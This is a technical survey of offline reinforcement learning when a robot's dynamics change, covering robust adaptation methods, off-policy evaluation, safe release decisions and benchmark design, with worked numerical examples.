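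A blocked joint doesn't fit well in the uncertainty set defined by the random factors. An ankle that can't move past 50 degrees would still move normally from 40 to 45, but a factor of 0.5 stops it at 42.5. On a movement from 49 to 52, the same factor takes the ankle to 50.5, which is past the limit. An engineer who expected a jam could instead build a limit into the learned model, at a different angle in each practice episode. The model would still have to predict how the rest of the body moves when the ankle stops short, and the old logs may contain nothing similar.

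### Preparing for a further change

A robot that has adapted to one fault may later develop another. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for policies that can be learned from outdated logs and also tolerate later changes. Its method, DROCO, needs some logs from the present environment but none from after the later change.

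One test of whether existing methods were fragile used a Hopper policy trained with IGDF, which selects old transitions by a contrastive score. The old logs came from a robot with restricted joints and the new ones from a normal robot. When the normal robot's joints were restricted during testing, the policy lost 41 per cent of its performance at the medium level and 72 per cent at the hard level. A policy trained with only a tenth of the new logs lost even more.

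DROCO applies an ordinary backup to new transitions and a cautious one to old transitions. In theory, the cautious backup uses a Wasserstein set, which limits how far outcomes can move. Unlike a Kullback–Leibler set, it can include outcomes absent from the data, such as an ankle that stops at 50 degrees. In place of this set, the paper uses a simpler rule that lets each recorded next state move by at most a distance ε. It treats the two as equivalent, but the simpler rule guards against fewer changes because the Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement. Within the Wasserstein set, an adversary could leave nine outcomes in ten unchanged and move the tenth by ten times ε, perhaps far enough to make the robot fall.

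The practical algorithm uses neither version directly. It trains an ensemble of models on the new logs and asks each one what would now follow the old state and action. The Bellman target for an old transition becomes

r + γ [ V(s′) − βu ], with u = V(s′) − the lowest value among the predicted next states

Suppose the recorded next state is worth 100 and three models predict states worth 20, 24 and 30. Then u is 80. With β = 1, the target uses 20 instead of 100, and with β = 0.5 it uses 60. DROCO also limits the influence of very large errors during training, because both the models and the lowest-value rule can be very inaccurate.

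This corrects the outdated next state and adds some caution, but as with RRPI, the caution arises only because the new logs are scarce, which makes the models disagree. With plenty of new data, all three models might predict a state worth about 25, and the margin for a further fault would almost disappear.

DROCO still did well in simulation. When the old logs came from robots with restricted joints, its score averaged 69.1 over 16 datasets, compared with 60.6 for OTDF and 57.8 for IQL trained on pooled logs. The researchers then changed HalfCheetah again after training. A mild joint restriction lowered DROCO's score by 19 per cent, from 67.4 to 54.4, and those of IGDF and OTDF by more than half. A mild change in body shape lowered DROCO's score by 42 per cent, OTDF's by 62 per cent and IGDF's by 79 per cent.

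The old logs came from a robot with a fault of the same type as the joint restriction, so the restriction was not entirely new to these policies. The change in body shape was new, and it reduced DROCO's performance about twice as much. Qiao and colleagues give the same explanation for the difference. The best β varied between tasks, from 0.1 on one Hopper dataset to 1.0 on one Walker2d dataset, and they found these values by running the policies in the simulator.

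## How can an adapted policy be judged before it is released?

With only 100 seconds of post-change logs, engineers can rarely show that an adapted policy will do better than the old one. Running it on the damaged robot would show whether it does, but they wanted to avoid that test, and a simulator helps only if it reproduces the fault. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates the return of one policy from data collected while running another.

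### Reweighting recorded episodes

The classic method is importance weighting. It multiplies each recorded reward by a weight that shows how much more or less likely the new policy π was than the behaviour policy β to take the actions that came before it. For one episode, the estimate is

Ĵ(π) = Σ γᵗ rₜ wₜ, with wₜ = [ π(a₀|s₀) / β(a₀|s₀) ] × … × [ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ) ]

and the final estimate is the average over episodes.

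Suppose the delivery robot has made 100 trips since the change, choosing route A with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.1. It succeeded on 27 of 90 trips on A and 7 of 10 on B. To evaluate a policy that always takes B, we give each trip on B a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each trip on A a weight of 0. The estimate is 10 × 7/100 = 0.7, which is B's success rate in the logs.

The probability of an episode depends on both the policy and the dynamics. The formula omits the dynamics because they cancel when both policies act in the same environment. If β acted before the change and π will act after it, they don't cancel, and each step should also include the ratio P_new(s′|s,a)/P_old(s′|s,a), which DARA estimates with its classifiers. Without this ratio, the formula applied to old logs would give a policy that always takes A a success rate of 0.9, although A now succeeds only 30 per cent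 of the time. The million old transitions that help with training therefore can't be used with this formula for evaluation.

The behaviour policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Many deployed controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so reweighting their logs cannot provide evidence about the other actions available there.

### Why five episodes are too few

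The 5,000 post-change transitions common in research amount to five full episodes of 1,000 steps. The weight at the end of an episode is the product of 1,000 ratios, so it can vary enormously even if each ratio is close to 1. Suppose each ratio is either 1.05 or 0.95, with equal probability. The final weight then has a mean of 1, a median of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 3.3. Over five episodes, the average weight has a standard error of 1.5, so the estimate for a reward late in the episode could easily be wrong by more than the reward itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,100 episodes, or about two million if the ratios were 1.1 and 0.9.

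Discounting reduces the problem because early rewards, which have steadier weights, count for more. But with γ = 0.99, the estimate for a robot that makes fifty decisions a second would be almost the same whether or not it fell after ten seconds.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns but introduces some bias. If one of the five episodes has a much larger weight than the others, the estimate will be close to that episode's return.

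### Value networks and learned models

Fitted Q evaluation avoids these products. It trains a Q network to satisfy the Bellman equation for the policy being judged, then averages the network's values over starting states. The estimates vary less, but the network has to assign values to actions that the logs may not contain. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that fitted Q evaluation substantially overestimated returns in several domains in the main earlier study of this approach. The method also has its own settings, which the researchers in that earlier study tuned through online trials.

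Another option is to learn the occupancy ratio, a weight for each state–action pair that measures how much more often the new policy would encounter that pair than it appears in the logs. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that the expected return is then the average weighted reward divided by 1 − γ. The ratio also depends on the dynamics, so it has to be learned from post-change logs.

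Engineers can also run the policy in a learned model, although the model's errors can compound over a long episode. Fellows and colleagues train an ensemble of models to represent the range of dynamics consistent with the logs. Their method, SOReL, estimates the policy's return as the median across simulated episodes and uses the spread to judge how reliable the estimate is. On standard simulated robots, its average error was less than a quarter that of fitted Q evaluation.

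Those tests used logs from the same environment in which the policy later ran. After a jam, the members of an ensemble trained on pooled logs could all make the same outdated prediction, as with RRPI, and their agreement would make a wrong estimate look reliable.

### Forecasting returns while conditions change

An estimate from last month's logs applies to last month's conditions. OPEN, a method by Chandak and colleagues, predicts a policy's performance in future episodes if the way conditions change stays fixed. It distinguishes passive change, such as corrosion, which happens whatever the agent does, from active change, such as wear from use, which the agent's actions cause. Both can occur together.

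With active change, the logs show only how conditions changed under the old policy. OPEN accounts for this in four steps:

1. Estimate by importance weighting what the new policy would have earned in each past episode i. Call this Ĵᵢ.
2. Multiply the next episode's estimate, Ĵᵢ₊₁, by ρᵢ, the weight of all the actions in episode i. This corrects for the old policy's effect on the conditions that followed.
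3. Use earlier estimates to predict each Ĵᵢ, which removes much of its noise.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the corrected value from step 2 from the denoised value in step 3, then apply the rule repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

The third step matters because noisy inputs distort a regression. Suppose true performance falls by 1 per cent per episode, so the correct rule multiplies it by 0.99. If the noise has the same mean square as the true performances, ordinary regression gives a factor of about 0.5 and predicts a collapse within a few episodes. The previous estimate can remove this distortion because it is related to the current performance but not to the noise in the current estimate.

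Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the walking-or-running robot, a car whose motor wears out with use, a diabetes simulator and air ambulance dispatch. Each test used 2,000 logged episodes to predict returns over the next 200, with 30 trials per setting. A method that ignored change became more biased as change sped up. An older method designed for passive change followed the trend better but was less accurate than OPEN, even on the diabetes task, where all change was passive. They attribute that result to the older method's sensitivity to its settings. Shimizu and colleagues also criticise it for extrapolating from the date alone, which can introduce considerable bias.

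These tests were much easier than judging a policy for a damaged robot. In three of the four domains, the old policy was an equal mixture of the new policy and random actions, so the logs covered the new policy's actions well. Episodes in the car task had at most 30 decisions. Even so, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied widely when change was fast. OPEN also gives no confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". They say it can't handle, for example, a motor that degrades without any visible effect until it breaks.

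If the dynamics can change arbitrarily, no method can predict a policy's next return from logs. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the return could then be anything between the lowest and highest possible values. Even a limit on how fast the dynamics change helps little over long episodes, as with the simulation lemma. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the next-state probabilities for any action shift by a total of 0.001 per episode. Under the paper's bound, the return can change by up to 9.9 per episode, so after about 20 episodes it could be anywhere from −100 to 100. The paper gives an example in which the bound is exact.

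### Testing whether a new policy is better

SPIN, the method in that 2020 paper, assumes instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. It forecasts a confidence interval for the performance of the old policy and of the candidate, and releases the candidate only if its lower bound is above the old policy's upper bound. SPIN uses one part of the logs to find the candidate and another to test it, because using the same data for both would favour policies that look good by chance.

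The table shows how often the released policy was worse than the old one in a simulated recommender system with seasonal changes in users' interests. The target was 5 per cent.

| Release rule | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Test that assumes no change | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN, half the data for testing | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

The test that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow, because faster change makes the estimates noisier and so fewer new policies pass the test.

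SPIN's assumption rules out sudden physical damage, as the researchers note. But if the ankle's condition is stable after the jam, engineers can make a similar comparison with post-jam logs alone. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this for a fixed environment, and adopts a new policy only if

estimated improvement − z × σ/√n > 0

where n is the number of test samples, σ is the standard deviation of the measured improvement and z sets the confidence level. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the rate of false approvals was at most 5 per cent.

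A robot with five episodes would almost certainly fail such a test. If the measured improvement is 100 points and the standard deviation between episodes is 500, passing at 95 per cent confidence takes 68 episodes, or about 23 minutes of walking at 20 seconds each. Importance weights add noise, which would increase the number of episodes needed.

### Choosing an algorithm and its settings without trials

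Engineers must also choose an adaptation method, its settings and the proportion of old data. The retuned IQL baseline showed how much a wrong proportion can hurt performance. If engineers hold out a fifth of the 5,000 new transitions to make these choices, they have only one full episode to judge by.

Held-out transitions are enough to compare how well models predict the next state, but they don't directly reveal a value function's error, because nobody observes the true values. Van der Laan and colleagues explain why a possible substitute, the squared Bellman error on held-out transitions, can favour the wrong candidate when transitions are random.

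Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 100 or one that gives 0, and the episode then ends. Without discounting, the true values of the three states are 50, 100 and 0. These values always miss their target by 50 at the first step and by 0 at the second, so the average squared error is 1,250. Incorrect values of 50, 75 and 25 miss by 25 at both steps, which gives a lower average squared error of 625.

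Their remedy compares the candidates in pairs. For each pair Qᵢ and Qⱼ, it calculates

| average of [ Qᵢ(s,a) − Qⱼ(s,a) ] × [ Qᵢ(s,a) − r − γQᵢ(s′,a′) ] | − penalty

and selects the candidate whose largest score against any rival is lowest. The first bracket doesn't depend on the next state, so random differences between next states average out instead of adding up as squares. In the example, the true values score 0 before the penalty and the false ones about 310. The penalty is the same for both.

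In tests on Hopper and a standard benchmark, the basic version was competitive with LSTD-Tournament, an earlier pairwise method from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), and was often more accurate on Hopper. It selects the best available estimate of a given policy's value, but if every candidate is wrong about an action missing from the new logs, the selected estimate will be wrong about it too.

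Ranking the policies themselves is harder. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains controllers that hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, ranks policies by the average value that their own Q networks give them at the end of training. It then runs each policy through 100 simulated episodes, which requires a simulator. Ranking by Q-values is risky in general because extrapolation error can inflate a policy's value and put it first. Conservative algorithms are also designed to lower some values, so their scores may not be comparable with those of other algorithms.

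The best evidence for choosing settings from logs comes from Fellows and colleagues. They extended SOReL's approach to other algorithms, using predictions from learned models to choose the settings. This worked at least as well as choosing them by off-policy evaluation, and was at least comparable with a leading method that tunes settings through online trials. But again, the dynamics didn't change between the logs and the test.

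*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) also compares hyperparameter settings in a model learned from logs, but for agents that keep learning after deployment. Unlike a fixed policy, such an agent may recover from a poor choice.

Published scores are an unreliable guide because, as Fellows and colleagues note, researchers often tune offline algorithms with online trials they don't report. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that counted these trials and found that plain imitation of the logs outperformed the other methods it compared.

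Good settings don't guarantee a good policy. Bozkurt and colleagues found that training with the same algorithm and settings but a different random seed could produce a very different result. They consider off-policy estimates generally too unreliable for choosing which policy to deploy, especially in a changing environment.

### Learning when to stop

If engineers can't show that a policy is good everywhere, they can limit where it acts. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) trains an agent to imitate an expert and to stop, or hand over to the expert, when its training no longer determines what to do. The paper allows the dynamics to change in any way.

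The SeqRejectron method needs recordings of an expert's states and actions from before the change, and recordings of the same expert's states, but not the actions, from after it. These requirements suit self-driving cars, where dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands. For a robot with a jammed ankle, the second set of recordings would require someone who can already make the robot walk, and engineers could then easily record the commands as well.

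For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, the method first finds all candidate policies that match the expert's recorded actions. It makes one the base policy and uses the post-change recordings to choose a few others as validators, so that they rarely miss a point where the base policy might depart from the expert. The agent follows the base policy until a validator would act differently.

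The guarantee covers both unnecessary stops and harmful actions. Let m be the number of recordings with actions and n the number without. With 95 per cent probability, and leaving out a small computational error,

rate of stopping in the unchanged environment ≤ Z/m

extra cost before stopping after the change ≤ C × ( η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n )

Here C is the highest possible cost of an episode, η is an adjustable tolerance, and Z grows with 1/η and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. If a fall has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the second line limits how much the agent's probability of falling before it stops can exceed the expert's.

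The data requirements are large. With 1,000 candidate policies and η = 0.04, Z is about 2,430. According to the formulas, lowering both limits to 0.1 requires about 24,000 episodes with actions and 235,000 without.

In experiments, a simplified version worked with only 30 episodes that included actions. The table shows how much of the return gap between the base policy and the expert this version closed by handing over, and how often it handed over when nothing had changed.

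| Task | Change | Gap closed | Handovers without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Part of the result is due to the expert, which finishes every episode handed over to it. On the pendulum, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the base policy in 96 per cent of the episodes with changed dynamics. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the agent stops after a change, so a large change could make it stop almost every time.

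The method handled milder changes less well. It closed only 11 to 14 per cent of the gap when the walker's motors were at 60 per cent torque or when there was wind. It closed none of the gap after a single shove, because the states that followed looked familiar. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than never handing over.

A simpler rule, which stops when too many independently trained policies disagree, did about as well on every task except the pendulum. Engineers could apply it to adapted policies trained with different settings and seeds, although the guarantee would no longer hold. Agreement would also mean little if all the policies had learned from the same outdated logs.

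### The release decision

Before comparing policies, engineers need to decide what performance is acceptable at all. They can then estimate a range for each policy from post-change logs:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The old policy's lower bound is acceptable, and the adapted policy's lower bound is not above the old policy's upper bound | Keep the old policy |
| The adapted policy's lower bound is acceptable, and either it is above the old policy's upper bound or the old policy's lower bound is unacceptable | Release the adapted policy with a stopping rule |
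| Neither lower bound is acceptable | Withdraw the agent |

The stopping rule in the second row helps only if stopping is safe. A wheeled robot can brake, but a legged robot that stops in mid-stride may fall, so it must be able to reach a stable posture or have an operator who can take over in time.

The old policy is easier to judge because its episodes since the change need no weights. Even so, five episodes without a fall are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a 45 per cent chance of falling in each episode. Showing at the same level that the chance is below 5 per cent would take 59 episodes without a fall, or about 20 minutes of walking.

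With only 100 seconds of logs, a 68 kg robot with a jammed ankle should therefore be withdrawn if a fall could injure someone or destroy the robot, even if the adapted policy's estimated value is high. For an arm that packs groceries, a much lower success rate may be acceptable, and a person can take over when it stops. If each attempt takes only a few decisions and the old controller sometimes varied its actions, the importance weights stay moderate. A few dozen attempts logged since the change could then be enough to justify releasing the adapted policy with a stopping rule.

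## How should robustness to changed dynamics be tested?

Researchers can test an adapted policy by running it in a simulator with changed dynamics, but an operator who has only logs cannot. For a fair test, researchers should give every method the same information, include simple alternatives for comparison, and test on changes that were not used for tuning. They also need to report more than an average score, because a policy for a walking robot can do well on average even if the robot falls whenever its ankle jams badly.

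### What to record about each method

Published scores are hard to compare when methods had different information. Five items account for most of the differences:

| Information | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Old logs | Their number, the policy that recorded them, and how many different dynamics they cover | DORA needs logs grouped by dynamics, while DARA needs logs from only one earlier environment |
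| New logs | Their number, and whether the policy that recorded them had already adapted | RIFT did worse with expert logs than with medium ones |
| Rewards | Whether the new logs contain them, and whether the agent receives them once deployed | DARA can do without rewards in the new logs, while IQL cannot |
| Change points | Whether the method knows when the dynamics changed, and by how much | Coursey and colleagues told their safe-learning algorithms about every change |
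| Tuning returns | How many policies the researchers ran in the changed environment to choose settings or a stopping point | Choosing the best stopping point raised RIFT's average considerably |

Knowing about a change can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit that alters simulated tasks while an agent is acting. The agent can receive no notice of a change, a signal that something has changed, or a signal that also gives the size of the change. At the most detailed level, an agent that plans ahead can also get an up-to-date model of the environment.

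In one experiment, agents balanced a pole on a cart while the pole's mass kept changing. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures, earned an average reward of 149 when it wasn't notified of the changes and 703 when it was. A fixed Q network, which has no model to update, earned 96 without notification and 101 with it. AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained network, ranked first without notification but third with it. We could therefore learn little about the algorithms from a ranking that mixed informed and uninformed agents.

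Run and Ding recommend reporting whether training included changes similar to those in the test, and how much history the agent can keep. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 17 robust algorithms, also records which methods train in deliberately altered environments. A method trained with weak motors should do better in a test with weak motors, so its score isn't comparable with that of a method trained only with normal motors.

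### Four policies to compare against

An adaptation method's score means little without four others from the same changed environment.

An adaptation method should be compared with three baselines. The first is the unadapted policy, trained only on the old logs, which shows how much the change in dynamics lowers performance. The second is an ordinary offline algorithm trained only on the new logs. If the adaptation method scores no higher than this baseline, the old logs have not helped. The third is the same algorithm trained on the pooled logs, with as much tuning as the new method received. It shows whether the method's special treatment of old transitions improves on simply pooling them.

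Equal tuning matters because picking the best of several noisy results inflates a score. With ten equally good settings and a standard error of 3 points, the score is inflated by about 4.6 points on average, compared with the 1.7 calculated earlier for two settings. The score of a baseline with only one setting is not inflated. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the setting with one group of random seeds and reporting its score with another.

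For *NeoRL-2*, a benchmark of seven offline tasks, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran every algorithm setting with three seeds and reported the best setting's average over the same three. They chose settings by running the policies because they consider current methods for evaluating policies from logs too unstable. Choosing and scoring a setting on the same runs biases its score upward, especially for algorithms with erratic results. On a rocket-landing task, for instance, RAMBO averaged −44 with a standard error of 263.

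The fourth score comes from a reference policy trained in the changed environment with as much interaction as it needs. It estimates the best performance still achievable after the change. Each changed environment needs its own reference, because a robot with a badly jammed ankle may never walk as well as a healthy one. The reference should also receive the same observations as the adapted policy. If it receives the ankle's true limit from the simulator, part of its advantage comes from information that the adapted policy can't access.

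### Measuring what adaptation achieves

With these scores, researchers can calculate the share of the loss that a method recovers:

share recovered = (adapted − unadapted) / (reference − unadapted)

If the unadapted policy scores 40, the adapted one 60 and the reference 90, the share of the gap closed is 20/50, or 40 per cent. A negative share means adaptation lowered the score. A share above 100 per cent means the reference was not the best possible policy, which can happen because its training is imperfect.

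The ratio becomes unstable when a change barely lowers the score. Suppose the three scores on a second task are 88, 86 and 90. The share is then −100 per cent, although the adapted policy lost only two points. Averaging the shares for the two tasks gives −30 per cent. Adding up the gains and losses across both tasks before dividing gives 18/52, or 35 per cent, which is a fairer summary. Researchers should publish the underlying scores whichever summary they use.

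A test at one shift size can also mislead. These two policies have the same mean score over five conditions:

| Share of ankle range left | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Policy B | 62 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 58 | 60 | 58 |

Policy A is better than B in four of the five conditions but nearly useless in the last. The mean weights all five equally, though they may be far from equally likely. If the ankle will either stay healthy or jam and keep only a fifth of its range, A has the higher expected score when the chance of a jam is below 18/66, or 27 per cent. An operator whose robot would break in a fall might still prefer B.

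The minimum covers only the tested conditions, and adding more can lower it but never raise it. Minima are therefore comparable only when they cover the same conditions. A search for harmful conditions can find failures that a regular grid misses, as one did for offline policies tested with weakened motors.

The first column shows how much performance is lost when nothing changes. If an ordinary policy scores 85 on a healthy robot, A scores 5 points lower and B scores 23 points lower. This measure matters most for policies prepared before a fault and for policies that keep correcting themselves, which can react to a change that never happened. For a policy trained for a jammed ankle, it matters only if the robot may keep using that policy after a repair.

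When an agent adapts during deployment, its final score leaves out the time it spent doing badly. Recovery time is the number of steps or episodes until its return comes within a chosen margin of the reference. Dynamic regret adds up the shortfall from the best policy for the conditions at each moment. Suppose the reference earns 90 per episode after a change, and two agents earn the following:

| Episode after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total shortfall |
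|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 40 | 60 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| Agent D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 100 |

C and D both have a dynamic regret of 100. With a margin of 10 points, C recovers in the third episode and D never does. If both continue at their latest level for five more episodes, C's regret rises to 125 and D's to 200. But D might be the better choice for a walking robot if a return of 40 means a fall.

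The benchmark an agent is compared with has to change with the environment. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips while route A succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and another 100 after A's rate drops to 30 per cent. Route B succeeds 70 per cent of the time throughout. A robot that always takes B completes about 140 trips, and one that always takes A completes about 120, so the robot that always takes B has no regret relative to the best fixed route. Switching from A to B when A's rate drops would complete about 160 trips, so that robot's dynamic regret is about 20 trips.

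Keplinger and colleagues point out that the best policy after a change is usually unknown. They instead take a set of policies that worked before the change and measure how much their average return differs afterwards. This difference is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show how much of a loss is avoidable. If average return falls from 95 to 40, adaptation could recover most of the loss if the best policy after the change scores 90, but very little if it scores 45.

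*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* combines performance before and after a change, final performance, recovery time and the amount regained into a single shift adaptation score, and reports the immediate drop in performance separately. A single score makes it easy to rank agents, but operators also need the separate figures because they may be able to tolerate a slow recovery but not a sharp initial drop.

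### What existing benchmarks can test

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks and ways to disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment. The disturbances can be random or chosen to worsen the agent's performance, and they can be combined. In one test with the four-legged ant, gravity follows a sine wave between normal and double strength while the wind also changes. All ten algorithms tested learn through interaction, so the results don't show how well a policy trained only on logged data would perform.

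The benchmark can apply the disturbance during both training and testing, or only during testing. Only the second mode represents a fault that nobody prepared for. Gu and colleagues used the first mode for their tests with changing gravity and body shape, so the drop in performance there shows that learning under changing conditions is hard. It doesn't measure how a finished policy responds to an unexpected change.

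NS-Gym gives researchers finer control over how dynamics change over time. One function sets when a parameter changes, such as at every step, at regular intervals or at random, and another sets the type of change, such as a fixed amount or a random walk. The same pole-balancing task can therefore represent slow wear or a sudden break. The main NS-Gym experiments use pole balancing and three grid worlds, and Keplinger and colleagues acknowledge that the range of environments is limited. NS-Gym also supplies no logs, but researchers could record their own by running a policy before the change and for a few episodes afterwards.

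*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) describes a benchmark in which the agent's own behaviour triggers the change. The agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If it stays still for too long, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears that opens the door instead. If it remains inactive, the grid grows, for example from 4 × 4 squares to 6 × 6. Few benchmarks test changes that the agent causes within an episode, although wear from use is one such change.

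The trigger makes scores harder to compare, though, because an agent that keeps moving may never face the new rules, while one that hesitates faces them often. The environment also exposes a variable that shows whether the rules have changed. An agent that receives this variable doesn't have to detect the change itself, so the variable should be listed in the record of the information each method receives.

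NeoRL-2 has logs, which the other three lack. Most of its datasets come from a single mediocre controller that always takes the same action in a given situation, as many industrial controllers do. Several contain 100,000 training transitions, but the nuclear fusion task has only 2,000. Polixir, the company that publishes the data, lists delays, outside influences such as wind, and strict safety limits among the tasks' difficulties.

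These conditions were hard for offline algorithms even without a change in dynamics. Gao and colleagues tested nine algorithms and counted a task as solved at a score of 95, which none reached on any task. Each algorithm beat the average return in the logs by more than 5 points on at most half of the tasks. A newer method, in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), did best on four of the seven datasets and had the highest total score.

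NeoRL-2 tests each policy in the same simulator that produced its training logs. One task varies the ground friction between episodes, but the agent can observe the friction and the logs already include the variation. Researchers could turn this task into a test of changed dynamics by hiding the friction value, training only on low-friction episodes, and testing on high-friction ones.

| Benchmark | Logs supplied | Change between training and test | Change over time |
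|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Gymnasium | None | Yes, in its test-only mode | Yes, at chosen intervals |
| NS-Gym | None | Yes | Yes, with control over timing and notification |
| AbideGym | None | Yes, in the rules of a puzzle | Yes, after inactivity |
| NeoRL-2 | Seven datasets | No | Only outside influences already present in the logs |

ODRL supplies logs from before and after a change in dynamics, but each changed environment then stays fixed. FORL's tests combine offline training with offsets that vary over time, but the dynamics don't change. A full test would need old logs, a few new ones, and dynamics that keep changing after deployment.

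RobustRLlib comes closer by testing offline, online and safe algorithms under 273 configurations of disturbances, including combined ones. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the changes grew. The advantage of robust methods over their standard counterparts was larger for online methods than for offline ones. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so a method built for changed dynamics still has to be tested on them.

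### Testing an agent whose weights stay fixed

Run and Ding propose a protocol that directly tests whether an agent with fixed weights can tell current evidence from outdated evidence. A good average return doesn't show that it can. In the protocol, the environment starts in one condition, switches to a second, and may later return to the first. Researchers vary only the history that the agent receives.

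For a robot whose ankle has just jammed, they would start from the same posture with four different histories:

1. No history.
2. Recent steps with the jammed ankle.
3. The same recent steps, plus earlier steps with the healthy ankle.
4. The robot's full history, cut off at the exact moment of the jam.

The first history shows how well the robot walks without adapting. The difference between its scores on the second and third shows how much outdated evidence misleads it. If the robot scores 75 with only current steps and 50 with healthy steps added, the outdated evidence lowers its score by 25 points. The fourth history shows how much the robot would gain from knowing exactly when the dynamics changed. If it does well with that history but badly when it has to select its own, better change detection would help more than a better gait.

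The second and third histories must match in every other respect. The third is longer, so researchers should pad the second with neutral content. Otherwise, the extra length alone could explain the difference. The outdated evidence should also show behavior the policy is likely to copy. A record of the healthy robot's best strides is a stronger test than a record of its stumbles, which would probably have little effect on the policy.

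A technician then repairs the ankle. An agent that relies only on its last few steps may have coped well with the jam, but it now has to recognise the healthy ankle again. An agent that kept its older experience could recover faster. Researchers can measure this by comparing recovery times. If a robot takes 40 seconds to adjust to its first wet floor and 5 seconds when the floor is wet again a week later, its memory has probably helped. To rule out general improvement during that week, they can repeat the test with the memory of the first wet floor removed.

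Run and Ding recommend simple baselines for each stage, including agents that receive no history, only recent history or all of it. The results also help locate faults in the method. For example, an agent that resists outdated evidence but does poorly when old conditions return has probably forgotten too much.

### Why tuning and test changes must differ

An engineer has to choose a method's settings before knowing which fault will occur. A test that lets researchers tune those settings on the fault used for evaluation removes this difficulty. The earlier robust-planning example, with two actions and four possible shifts in probability, shows how much this can inflate the results.

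Tuning the size of the uncertainty set separately for each shift would select action 1 for the first two shifts and action 2 for the others, averaging 8.06. But an engineer who has to choose one setting for all the shifts would average 7.50 with action 1 or 7.68 with action 2. Achieving the tuned average would require knowing the size of the change in advance.

Researchers should use some changes for tuning and keep others for the final test. For example, they might tune on ankles with 80 and 40 per cent of their normal range of motion, then test on ankles with 60 and 20 per cent. The 60 per cent case lies between the tuning conditions, while the 20 per cent case is more severe than either. A different type of fault, such as a weak motor, differs even more from the tuning conditions. DROCO's performance, for example, fell about twice as much under an unfamiliar type of fault as under a familiar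 one.

The timing of changes should also differ between training and testing. If the ankle always jams at step 1,000 during training, an agent can learn to switch gaits at step 1,000 without detecting the jam. For this reason, Run and Ding recommend testing on unseen schedules and reporting how much the results vary between them.

### Why one change at a time is not enough

Most experiments alter one physical parameter, such as gravity or motor strength. This makes it clear what caused a drop in performance, but a robot that tolerates two changes separately may fail when they occur together.

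Testing one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur when two parameters change together. Suppose lifting a leg takes 60 per cent of a healthy motor's maximum torque. A worn motor that produces only 70 per cent of that maximum can still lift the leg. A healthy motor can also lift the leg with a load that raises the required torque by 30 per cent, to 78 per cent of the maximum. But the worn motor can't lift the loaded leg.

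Testing every combination of parameter values soon requires many tests. Four parameters with five values each, including the normal one, give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Changing at most one parameter takes only 17 tests, and adding every combination of two changed parameters brings the total to 113. Researchers could run those 113 tests, a random sample of the rest, and a search for the most harmful combinations.

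Randomly sampled changes are a poor guide to real wear, because real changes tend to occur together. One damaged part may increase a joint's friction, delay its response and make its sensor readings less accurate. Maintenance records and measurements from worn machines can show which combinations are realistic. They may also reveal effects that the simulator leaves out. If a worn gear lets a joint move slightly before the motor engages, a simulator that can change only the joint's friction won't reproduce the fault at any setting.
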